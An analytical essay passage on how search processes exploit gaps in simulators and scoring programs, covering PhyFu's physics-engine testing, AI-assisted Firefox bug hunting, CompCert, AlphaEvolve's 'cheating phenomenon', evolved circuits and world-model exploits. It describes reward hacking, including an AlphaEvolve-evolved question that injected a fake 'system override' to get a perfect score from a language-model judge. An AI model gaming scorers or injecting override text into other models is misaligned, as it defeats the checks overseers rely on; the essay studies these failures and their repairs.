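An emulator can be tested against a real processor, but a physics engine can't be tested against a real robot in the same way, because nobody can put the robot into ten thousand exact starting positions. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, considered comparing engines with one another instead but rejected the idea, because correct engines give different answers. Some use different equations for the same material, and others solve the same equations in different ways.

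The weight on a spring, which gains energy under the simple Euler method, shows how large such differences can be. The implicit Euler method, which many engines prefer for its stability, uses the new position and velocity on the right-hand side:

new *x* = *x* + *h*(new *v*),  new *v* = *v* − *hω*²(new *x*).

The same algebra as before then gives

(new *v*)² + *ω*²(new *x*)² = (*v*² + *ω*²*x*²) / (1 + *h*²*ω*²).

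With steps of a hundredth of a second and *ω* = 10, the simple method multiplies the energy by 2.7 every second and the implicit method divides it by 2.7. A third method, symplectic Euler, updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position, and its energy fluctuates slightly without drifting. All three programs could be free of coding errors, but a search for fast swimmers could gain free energy only from the simple method.

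Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov had faced the same difficulty in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), which ran identical models in five engines. They checked whether energy and momentum stayed constant where they should, and compared each engine with itself at a much smaller time step. Each engine did best on the kind of system its developers had built it for. MuJoCo did best on the robotics tests, but its own developers ran the comparison. Comparing an engine with itself reveals errors that shrink with the time step, but not a wrong model of friction, because both runs use that model.

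Xiao and colleagues' tool, PhyFu, relies on a different principle. They argue that in a frictionless, predictable system, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state. PhyFu runs a simulation, changes the starting state slightly and then tries to undo the change, using only the difference between the two final states. To do this, it uses the engine's *gradients*, which are the engine's calculations of how the final state would respond to small changes in the starting state. If the final states come to match while the starting states still differ, PhyFu reports an error in the simulated motion. If the final states never match, it reports an error in the gradients.

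The team tested Brax from Google, Warp from NVIDIA, Nimble from Stanford, and Taichi, which began at MIT. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one more complicated system, such as a robot arm. Out of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) produced an error, with at least 400 for every combination of engine and system. Nearly all the errors were silent, and only about two dozen inputs caused a crash.

These results do not show thousands of defects. When the paper appeared, the team had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. Xiao and colleagues regard 341 of the errors as possible false alarms, and there may be more. Their principle requires a system that is not chaotic, but each collision between balls magnifies small differences. A correct engine could therefore fail the test on some of the bouncing-ball inputs, which made up half of the total.

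They describe one bug from each engine:

| Engine | Fault | What it affects | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taichi | Compiler mistranslates one instruction when it generates gradient code | Gradients | Coding error |
| Warp | Stored graphics-card code breaks the gradient calculation when replayed | Gradients | Coding error |
| Nimble | Simultaneous collisions count twice | Motion | Coding error |
| Brax | Contact registers only at the end of each time step | Motion | Borderline |

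The faults in Taichi and Warp could hardly cause an exploit. A wrong gradient sends the search in a bad direction, but the simulated motion and therefore the score remain correct. Evolution and other methods that don't use gradients would be unaffected.

Nimble's fault is more dangerous. When several objects collide at once, the engine applies each impulse twice, so velocities change by double the proper amount. Xiao and colleagues say that this doubles the total momentum of the system. That can't be right for two free bodies, which receive equal and opposite impulses whose sum is zero however often the engine applies them. The quantity that goes wrong is energy. Suppose two equal balls meet head-on at speed *v* and should separate at a speed of *ev* each, where *e* measures their bounciness. Each ball's velocity should change by (1 + *e*)*v*. If it changes by twice that, the balls separate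 at (1 + 2*e*)*v*, and their energy is

(1 + 2*e*)²

times what it was before the collision. For perfectly bouncy balls the factor is nine. A search for robots that throw far would have every reason to arrange simultaneous collisions.

Brax has the same fault as the cart and wall example. A user had found it independently after getting poor training results, and a developer called the issue "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

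PhyFu can also choose starting states at random or favour those far from states that have already passed the test. The second method typically found 30 to 40% more errors, and in one case almost three times as many. Some faults, like Nimble's, appear only when several objects collide at once, which random choice seldom produces. These results agree with the prediction that stronger search finds more, but they count inputs rather than separate faults, so the same few bugs could have caused all the errors.

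### A contact problem with no solution

PhyFu leaves out friction, which causes the most serious problems in rigid-body physics. In 1895 the French mathematician Paul Painlevé pointed out that the laws of rigid bodies can contradict the standard law of friction. Careful programming cannot remove this contradiction, because it is in the equations.

Take a thin, uniform rod of mass *m* whose lower tip slides along a rough floor. The tip is in front and the rod leans back over the floor at an angle *θ*. The floor pushes up on the tip with a force *N*, and friction pulls the tip backwards with a force *μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. If the rod is not yet turning, the tip's upward acceleration is

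*a* = −*g* + *pN*/*m*,  where *p* = 1 + 3cos²*θ* − 3*μ* sin*θ* cos*θ*.

In *p*, the 1 comes from the floor's push lifting the whole rod, and 3cos²*θ* comes from that push turning the rod in the direction that raises the tip. The third term comes from friction, which turns the rod the other way and drives the tip down.

A rigid floor imposes two conditions. The tip can't accelerate into the floor, and the floor pushes only while the tip stays on it. Normally *p* is positive, and a push of *mg*/*p* cancels gravity and keeps the tip at floor level. But at an angle of about 63 degrees, where tan*θ* = 2, and with *μ* = 1.5, *p* is −0.2. If the floor doesn't push at all, the tip accelerates downwards through it at *g*. If the floor pushes with a force equal to the rod's weight, the tip accelerates downwards at 1.2*g*. A harder push increases the downward acceleration further, so no value of *N*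 satisfies both conditions.

If the rod is instead turning fast enough for its tip to lift off unaided, the equations have the opposite defect. When *p* is negative, they have two valid solutions, one in which the tip leaves the floor and one in which it stays on the floor, and the program has to pick one.

For a thin rod this requires a friction coefficient above 4/3, which is higher than that of most materials. Bodies with their mass closer to the centre have the same problem at lower friction. A real rod bends a little, and its tip jams or hops.

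A physics engine has to change the contact problem to solve it. It can let bodies sink slightly into each other and push back like a spring, or it can replace the force with a sudden impulse that stops the point of contact within one time step. Engines differ in which method they use, but both are approximations that would remain even if the code had no bugs. MuJoCo uses the first method, which may be why the hide-and-seek agents could force a ramp through a wall.

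A sceptic can still say that few robots ever get into Painlevé's configuration, and that a modeller who needs to can simulate bodies that bend, although this takes more computation. The paradox proves that code can't be correct for ideal rigid bodies in every position, but it doesn't prove that the departures from reality raise anybody's score.

### Faults that several engines share

Comparing engines can help locate the cause of an exploit. If an exploit works in one engine and fails in several others, the most likely cause is a local defect, such as Nimble's double impulses. If it works in engines built by independent teams, the teams probably made the same assumption, such as checking for contact only at fixed moments. If every engine has an exploit but no two engines share one, defects are widespread even though each is local, and patching one engine would give no information about the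 next. Xiao and colleagues describe four bugs that fit this last pattern best, but they chose one representative case per engine and did not try each bug on the other three.

Many programs also descend from shared code. Unicorn, another emulator, was developed from QEMU, so a fault in both may just be a copy. Angr, a tool for analysing programs, has a different origin. On ARM's main 32-bit instruction set, QEMU differed from a real board on 31.5% of the bit patterns where Angr did. In its own, larger test, QEMU differed on only 7.7% of all the patterns. The two programs therefore differ from the board on the same patterns about four times as often as chance would suggest. Nearly all of these cases arise where ARM's specification leaves the behaviour open, and there separate teams would be expected to guess differently from the chip's designer.

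Independent teams can also make the same mistake. Simultaneous collisions are a hard special case in any collision routine, and programmers learn from the same textbooks. An exploit that works in three engines might come from a shared approximation or from three similar oversights. To find out which, someone has to check the designs to see whether the behavior was intended.

### Does the supply run out?

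Nobody seems to have tested a physics engine repeatedly over years, with the same method, to see whether its faults become rarer. Security researchers have far more data of this kind, and they disagree about what it shows.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves noticeably fewer for others to find. He found no clear evidence that the rate of discovery in particular programs fell over time. The data were consistent with a constant rate, which would mean that the known vulnerabilities were a small fraction of a very large total.

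Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied fifteen versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated old code from new, because faults in new code can hide a decline in the old. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of vulnerabilities present from the start became rarer. But the decline was slow, with a median lifetime for these vulnerabilities of at least 2.6 years. If half of the remaining vulnerabilities disappeared every 2.6 years, it would take more than eight years for their number to fall to a tenth.

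A falling rate of bug discovery can be misleading. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, on almost three hundred open-source programs. They report that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed by a constant factor. If that factor is two and one machine finds ten bugs in a day, finding twenty in a day takes 1,024 machines.

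The reason is that bugs differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. Suppose each tenfold range of odds contains the same number of bugs, with as many between one in a million and one in ten million as between one in a hundred thousand and one in a million. Each tenfold increase in the total number of inputs then yields the same number of new bugs. With constant effort, a team would find as many new bugs in its second year as in years three and four together, or in years five to eight. The rate of discovery falls steadily even though the supply of undiscovered bugs hardly shrinks.

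The decline that Ozment and Schechter reported could therefore mean either that faults are running out or that the remaining ones are harder to find. If the budget for searching a simulator stays fixed, patching will eventually seem to have worked, but if it grows tenfold every few years, searches will keep finding new faults at a steady rate.

### Firefox in 2026

A large change in the strength of search tests these ideas better than years of constant effort. One such change came in 2026, when Mozilla used two of Anthropic's AI models to look for security holes in its Firefox browser. Work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more holes, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that it will soon be possible to find them all. (A zero-day is a vulnerability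 that attackers can use before the developers know of it.) The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high in severity, and that some had been in the code for fifteen or twenty years. Firefox received between 20 and 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, then 423 in April 2026. An estimate of the remaining bugs based on the steady monthly figures would have been far too low.

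Any program of fixed size has a finite number of defects, but that doesn't mean anyone is close to finding them all. So far the figures show only that a stronger search found about twelve times as many holes as a weaker one. The systematic reading predicts this result, but a very buggy program would also produce it. If a third search, at least as strong as the second, found very little, that would be evidence that the defects are running out.

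Mozilla's better argument is that it has seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to continue because people designed Firefox in separate parts that other people can understand. This is reasonable, though a model that finds bugs by reading code the way experts do may miss bugs that experts couldn't find.

Two separate searches of the same frozen version would give a rough estimate of how many bugs remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 271 bugs and another finds 200, with 150 on both lists. The first search found three quarters of the bugs in the second. If it also found three quarters of all the bugs, the total is about 361, and both searches missed about 40. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches find the easy bugs first. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this method can't count bugs that neither search can find. It can't be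 applied to Mozilla's two rounds, because Mozilla had fixed the 22 bugs from the first round before the second.

New bugs also appear as software changes. Mozilla adds in a footnote that AI-written code could make programs too complex for people to understand, so that bugs become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Ordinary updates already introduce bugs into physics engines. Xiao and colleagues had to test an older release of Nimble because a new bug kept crashing a later one.

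In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but he adds the condition that they write patches and get them to users quickly. That condition matters less for simulators, because a researcher whose agent exploits a simulator is its user and often the person who patches it, and can freeze the code once it works.

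### Security holes and gaps that raise a score

An attacker or a search algorithm needs only one usable fault, even if developers have fixed many others. Some faults could serve both. In Feldt's aircraft experiment, for example, an overflow made violent landings score as gentle ones, and overflows are also a classic source of security holes.

In other respects a browser is a poor comparison for a simulator, because it doesn't model anything outside itself. Nearly all of its security holes are coding errors, where the program does something its designers never intended. Even if Mozilla found all of them, the result would apply only to a simulator's coding errors, not to its modelling gaps. Nobody could remove gaps such as Painlevé's paradox or the Euler method's drift by looking for mistakes in the code.

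The two kinds of fault also differ in how easily people notice them. Fuzzers are best at finding crashes, because crashes are easy to detect. But a crash usually ends a simulation without a score, so a search gains nothing by causing one. The faults that raise scores leave the program running and produce a plausible number. PhyFu found thousands of silent errors and only two dozen crashes, which suggests that ordinary software testing misses most of the faults in a physics engine.

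Finally, none of these counts measures whether a defect would help an agent score higher. Any security hole is useful to an attacker, but a simulator error that makes a robot's arm land two centimetres too far to the left may not raise any agent's score. Xiao and colleagues could test whether agents exploit the errors on their list by training agents in each engine before and after a fix and measuring how much the score falls.

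## Cases with no coding error to blame

If coding errors were the only cause of exploits, a search would find none in a correctly coded program, and nothing similar should happen without a simulator. Work in software verification, automated mathematics and electronics is relevant to these two predictions.

### Software with a proof of correctness

Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, while *formal verification* covers every input by proving that the program meets a written specification, with a computer checking each step. The proof is only as reliable as the specification and the description of whatever the program runs on, such as the processor.

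CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, with a proof that the instructions do what the program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, their tool for writing random C programs that have only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, much as testers compare emulators with real chips. Every compiler, including CompCert, produced wrong code without warning for at least one valid program.

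Six of CompCert's faults were in its front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof did not cover. One of them was a plain coding error in how the compiler checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. It treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the comparison came out false.

Two further bugs were in code that had a proof. To reserve memory, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so it can't go below −32,768. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC omitted this limit. That description is a small model of a real chip, so the omission is a modelling gap. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so nobody received wrong code.

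Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. These stages rearrange a program to make it faster. By early 2011, CompCert's developer had extended the proof to some of the faulty front-end code, and Yang's team had spent about six years of processor time testing the latest version without finding a case where it produced wrong code.

This supports part of the implementation reading, that coding errors are avoidable. A team willing to write the proofs can apparently remove them from a large, complicated program. However, Csmith doesn't generate floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of a physics engine. Ordinary patching had also come close to that standard. LLVM 2.8, an unverified compiler whose developers had been fixing the bugs Csmith found, produced wrong code for only about two random programs in a million. A search for exploitable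 faults would test either compiler harder than random programs do.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer for the same program. The team thinks this is mainly because each compiler represents programs internally in its own way. If coding errors in simulators coincide as rarely, comparing engines is a good way to identify shared assumptions. But physics engines share more of their mathematics, so their coding errors may coincide more often.

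John Regehr, one of the team, later returned to testing CompCert. He pointed out that confidence in it depends on details such as whether the formal descriptions of C and of Intel's x86 processors are right. With a proof, people have to check those descriptions instead of the program. The descriptions are shorter and easier to inspect, but nobody can prove that they match a physical chip.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree even when messages are lost. The team found 16 bugs in three verified systems, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team looked for bugs there in particular. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools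 and the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk. One data store, for example, relied on the network never delivering the same packet twice, but it used an internet protocol that allows duplicates.

No agent was searching these programs for a high score, so they show that such gaps exist but not whether an agent would gain by exploiting them. A proof that a simulator correctly implements the Euler method would also prove that its springs gain energy. A stronger specification could require that energy never grows, and proving that a simulator meets it would rule out the free energy that Sims's swimmers used. That proof would not establish whether the simulated water pushes back on a fin as real water does.

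### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

Automated mathematics combines strong search with short scoring programs that have well-defined targets. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, as in the search for solar panel designs, and a scoring program supplied by the user grades the results. In the mode that users mostly chose, each evolved program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

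In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest. The team also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. A typical loophole was a scoring program that checked a condition only at selected points when the condition had to hold everywhere.

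The first problem that the team tried shows how this happens. Take a function *f* that is never negative and has a total area of 1. Slide a copy of it sideways by a distance *t* and measure the overlap

*g*(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x*.

The question is how large the smallest overlap can be as *t* runs from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

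They don't describe the function, but a simple example shows the weakness of numerical integration. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at a thousand evenly spaced points. A curve with a height of 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has no area under it, but the program reports an area of 1. On this problem, a function would gain from this error only if its spikes fell on the sample points when the program measured the overlap and between them when it measured the total area.

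Numerical integration is a standard method, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had coded it wrongly, so this looks like a modelling gap. The word "always" also means that enough search found the gap every time on this problem, which is a rare claim.

In hindsight, the team would allow only step functions, which stay constant on intervals of equal width *w*. The reason this helps can be worked out in two lines. If the heights are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the overlap at a shift of *k* whole steps is exactly *w* times the sum of the products *a*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₊ₖ. For a shift that is a fraction *s* of the way to the next whole step, each step overlaps two neighbours in the proportions 1 − *s* and *s*, so

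*g*((*k* + *s*)*w*) = (1 − *s*) *g*(*kw*) + *s* *g*((*k* + 1)*w*).

The overlap therefore follows a straight line between whole steps, so its lowest point must be at one of them, provided that a whole number of steps fits into the range of shifts. A program that checks the overlap at each whole step has then covered every possible shift, with only rounding errors in the last decimal places.

The team never went back to that problem, but it used step functions to set new records on closely related ones. For a constant that measures how flat the overlap of a function with its own mirror image can be, AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961, ahead of the 0.902 that two mathematicians had reached independently. Its function has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard to plot. This solution is valid, but the false solution to the first problem was also highly irregular,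 so an odd appearance is poor evidence of an exploit.

### A wrong assumption between correct points

A second problem had a different kind of fault. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs, and the problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can contain with a given share of the possible edges. A graph with half of them need not contain any triangles, but in a graph with two thirds, at least 2/9 of all possible triples must form triangles. Alexander Razborov had already proved the minimum for every share in between, so the team knew the right answer and wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve would find it.

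AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted the edge density and triangle density of each, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines. The score soon beat the proven optimum because the straight lines could pass below the true curve of minimum triangle density. Between edge densities of one half and two thirds, that curve bulges above the straight line that joins its ends. At 0.6, for example, Razborov's formula gives a minimum triangle density of 0.1415, but the straight line passes through 0.1333, where no graph exists. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of such bulges as possible.

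Every graph it supplied was legitimate, and the program calculated every density correctly. Only the assumption about what lies between two graphs was wrong. That mistake was in the mathematics, so checking the code against its design would not have found it. Georgiev and colleagues fairly call it a mistake in their approach, and a sceptic could call it carelessness.

Their repair relies on two simple facts. The true minimum never falls as edges are added, and it never rises by more than three times the increase in edge density. A graph with edge density *ρ* and triangle density *t* therefore guarantees that the true curve is no higher than *t* at any lower density, and no higher than

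*t* + 3(*ρ′* − *ρ*)

at any higher density *ρ′*. The new score is the area under the lowest of these guarantees. With graphs only at one half and two thirds, the program now credits 0.222 at a density of 0.6, which is far too pessimistic. AlphaEvolve can lower that figure only by supplying a real graph with a density near 0.6. Since no guarantee ever falls below the true curve, no selection of graphs can beat the optimum, and with this score the search converged on Razborov's curve.

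The same principle worked for the moving sofa problem, which resembles the cart and the wall. The problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path made of many small movements, and the scoring program cut away every part of the shape that left the corridor. A program that checks only separate positions along the path would miss a sofa that clips the corner while moving from one position to the next.

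Georgiev and colleagues closed this gap by counting only the parts of the sofa that they could prove never touched a wall. Suppose no point of the sofa travels farther than a distance *d* between two checks. At any moment between the checks, each point is then within *d*/2 of one of its two checked positions. If both positions are farther than *d*/2 from every wall, the point cannot have touched a wall. Smaller movements between checks reduce how much of the sofa this rule excludes unnecessarily.

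For the original problem, the search came within 0.02% of the shape now known to be the best. In a three-dimensional version, where the best earlier candidates had volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77, it found a shape with an estimated volume of 1.84. The team claims only 1.81 as proven, which is less than 2% below the estimate and still beats the earlier candidates. The standard software for intersecting solid shapes was unsuitable because its errors accumulated over thousands of intersections.

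### Did the exploits continue?

Other problems in the collection needed other guards:

| Goal | Weak point | Guard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance | Points placed almost on top of each other have almost equal distances | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side | Three others, never four |
| Infinite cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other | Rounding errors when cylinders are nearly parallel | All contacts must lie inside a fixed cube | Seven cylinders, not eight |
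| Points in the plane with few convex polygons among them | Triples that are almost in a line | Worst possible score for such triples | No false solutions |
| Many points lying on many lines | Rounding hides whether a line hits a point or just misses it | Whole-number points and fractional slopes | Known grid pattern |

The polygon guard shows how exact a patch sometimes has to be. If a point moves sideways by a tiny distance *η*, its distance from a vertex *D* away grows by only about *η*²/(2*D*). Dividing the error by the shortest side would leave a value proportional to *η*, so squeezing the points together would still lower it. Dividing by the square of the shortest side leaves a constant, so squeezing gains nothing. This may be why the team chose the square.

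Some of these problems also test for exploits, because they have no valid solution or probably have none. Mathematicians have proved that any 17 points in the plane, with no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon. AlphaEvolve's task was to find 17 points that don't. Only an exploit could have succeeded, and AlphaEvolve stopped at an arrangement with a single hexagon. It is also probably impossible to arrange eight cylinders so that they all touch one another. The search reduced the error to about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders but couldn't get below 0.003 for eight, although any remaining numerical slack would have helped it.

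This is the clearest evidence so far that patches can work completely, and it supports one claim by Dharna and colleagues, that rigorous verification can turn a tendency to exploit into a means of discovery. It also counts against a strong version of the systematic reading, in which search at this scale finds an exploit in every finite program. No exploit exists if the score is a proven bound on the true quantity.

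The integer grid used as a guard also excludes some arrangements of points and lines that exist in the plane, so the best arrangement might be out of reach. Exact arithmetic can't help when the score measures the wrong thing. One experiment examined how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. The mathematicians cared about sets that grow without limit, but the computer could test only small ones. Certain features of the number system, such as having four units instead of two, improved the scores of small sets but would hardly matter for very large ones. Georgiev and colleagues warn against reading such results as evidence about the limit.

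AlphaEvolve could still exploit a scorer that had no exact definition. In one logic puzzle, a cheap language model played characters, some of whom were supposed to lie, and AlphaEvolve had to get the truth from them. It evolved a question that announced a system override and ordered the model to answer truthfully, which earned a perfect score. Like the ring weakness in KataGo, this fault is hard to fix because nobody can fully specify how the model should respond.

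### Why a physics engine cannot copy this

Mathematicians can make these scores exact because their targets, like chess, have complete definitions. A set of 17 points, for example, is fully defined by its coordinates. Even where the team used approximate arithmetic, a theorem could account for the remaining error. In a problem about packing spheres around a central one, the program accepted overlaps below about 10⁻²⁰ because simple mathematical results show that an exact solution then exists nearby.

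Part of the method carries over to simulators. *Interval arithmetic* stores each number as a lower and an upper limit guaranteed to contain the true value, and widens the limits whenever it rounds. If a program also adds a proven limit on the error of each time step, it can enclose the exact solution of its equations. Scoring a swimmer by the lower limit of its speed would remove any gain from the Euler method's drift. Over long runs, however, collisions magnify small uncertainties until the limits are too far apart to be useful.

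The theorem that links the score to the target doesn't carry over. The triangle repair depends on a proof that the curve never rises faster than a slope of 3. For a robot's foot on gravel, an engineer could assume that friction lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and score each gait by its worst result in that range. This resembles the randomisation that Jakobi recommends, and it is sound if the range is right. But the range comes from measurements on some patches of gravel, and nobody can prove that friction on the next patch will fall within it, or that only friction varies.

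### A circuit that used its own chip

Searches on real hardware use no simulator. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring a user can change by loading a new configuration. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the best-known result, a circuit that had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it both tones and scored how much its output differed between them.

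Engineers would normally solve this by counting a clock's ticks to time each wave. Thompson provided no clock and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, tens of thousands of times faster than even the quicker tone repeats. Even so, after a few thousand generations, evolution had produced a circuit that separated the tones almost perfectly.

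To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them one after another at a constant value and watched the output. Most had no effect. A few of those that did had no connection through which they could influence the output. Fixing these cells made the circuit work less well, although it should have changed nothing according to the chip's digital description, in which a cell affects others only through its wires. Thompson suggested that they acted on the other cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not identify the mechanism.

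The digital description of a chip is an abstraction that holds for circuits that follow the usual design rules, including the use of a clock. Thompson deliberately dropped those rules, and evolution exploited physical effects that the rules exist to suppress. No program was wrong and the chip was not faulty, so this case does not fit Lehman and colleagues' description of search exposing "software or hardware bugs".

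Because of this, the circuit worked less well in another area of the same chip, and it was reliable only over the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. In later experiments, Thompson applied something close to Jakobi's remedy to real chips. He scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, and evolution then produced circuits that tolerated the differences.

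Thompson's circuit is not an exploit by the definition used here, because it ran on the real system and did the job he had set. It is still good evidence for the reach claim, since it shows that an ordinary evolutionary search can find and use effects too obscure for the person running it to identify afterwards.

Thompson's circuit is a weaker guide to when search benefits from a simulator's omissions. On real hardware, search can use any physical effect that the designer did not account for. In a simulator, a missing effect can't be used, so search gains only if its absence removes an obstacle. The cart benefits from the lack of skidding because skidding would have slowed it down. A simulator that left out electromagnetic coupling between cells would never have produced Thompson's circuit.

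### An oscillator that became a radio

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, report a similar case in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave on its own. Evolution could connect transistors on a circuit board by opening and closing programmable switches, and they scored each candidate by its output wave.

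Some of the high-scoring circuits were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They picked up signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's metal tracks served as the aerial, and open switches, which still leak a minute current, provided the input. Bird and Layzell had thought of both as passive parts of the apparatus.

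A sceptic can reply that the fault was in the scoring. The equipment sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, so any signal that stayed stable for that long could earn a good score. On this view, the radio is another case of a wrong reward, like the robot flipping the block over.

The reply is right that the rule was necessary for the result, since a test that could tell whether a circuit was generating its own wave would have rejected every receiver. But the rule was not sufficient. If Bird and Layzell had used the same 2-millisecond rule in a standard circuit simulator, a circuit could have got a steady wave only by producing it, because such a program contains no radio signals unless someone adds them. The rule was adequate for the physical system the designers had in mind. Unlike the block reward, it failed because they had left out the radio signals in the laboratory.

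It is also unclear whether a longer sample would have helped. At 25 kilohertz, 2 milliseconds is enough for 50 complete waves, so the test was not obviously careless. Computers time many of their signals with quartz crystals, which are usually much steadier than an oscillator made from bare transistors. If the signals in the laboratory came from such a source, requiring more stability could have eliminated real oscillators and kept the radios. But if the signals came and went with the computers' activity, a sample of several seconds would have excluded the radios.

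Two further sets of runs would separate the explanations. In the first, the researchers would keep the computers running but sample each output for ten seconds instead of 2 milliseconds. If receivers still evolved, the short sample was not the cause. In the second, they would keep the 2-millisecond rule but put the board in a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Receivers should then no longer evolve, and the runs would show whether the rule alone leads to anything other than oscillators.

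## Transfer tests: training inside an imperfect model and checking outside it

Thompson's circuits ran on real chips from the start, so he had no simulated score to compare with a real one. To measure how much a simulator's gaps reduce a policy's performance, researchers have to train the policy in the simulator and then run it in the real system.

The purest cases of modelling gaps involve *learned world models*, neural networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions and then stand in for a simulator. Programmers write the code that trains the network, but not the rules it learns. In a learned imitation of a game, for example, no programmer writes the rule for how a fireball moves, so none can have written it incorrectly. The training code may contain mistakes, but even a network trained exactly as designed will mispredict some things, and those errors are modelling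 gaps.

### Monsters that never fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a task in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The training data came from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, which had a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could then imitate the game, and an evolutionary algorithm tuned a controller with only 1,088 adjustable weights inside that imitation.

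In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also make a forming fireball vanish by moving in a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads the network into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to letting a player see inside the game engine. The controller only computed a weighted sum of its inputs and still found these exploits, so keeping a policy simple is not much protection.

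They tested randomness as a remedy. The second network predicts several possible next frames with a probability for each, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *τ*, changes the probabilities, usually by raising each to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 5% chance of firing at each step when *τ* = 1, that chance falls to 0.3% at *τ* = 0.5 and to less than one in a trillion at *τ* = 0.1. At *τ* = 1.3 it rises to 9%. Higher temperatures also make the fireballs' paths less predictable.

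Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then averaged its score over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost the maximum in the model but no better than random play in the real game.

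At *τ* = 0.1, though, the controller hardly needed an exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters then fail to shoot whatever the player does, so nearly every policy scores well and the search gets no useful signal. The big loss in the first row therefore comes more from a useless model than from a policy that exploits it. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence for the systematic reading, because there the policy had to move in a particular way to benefit.

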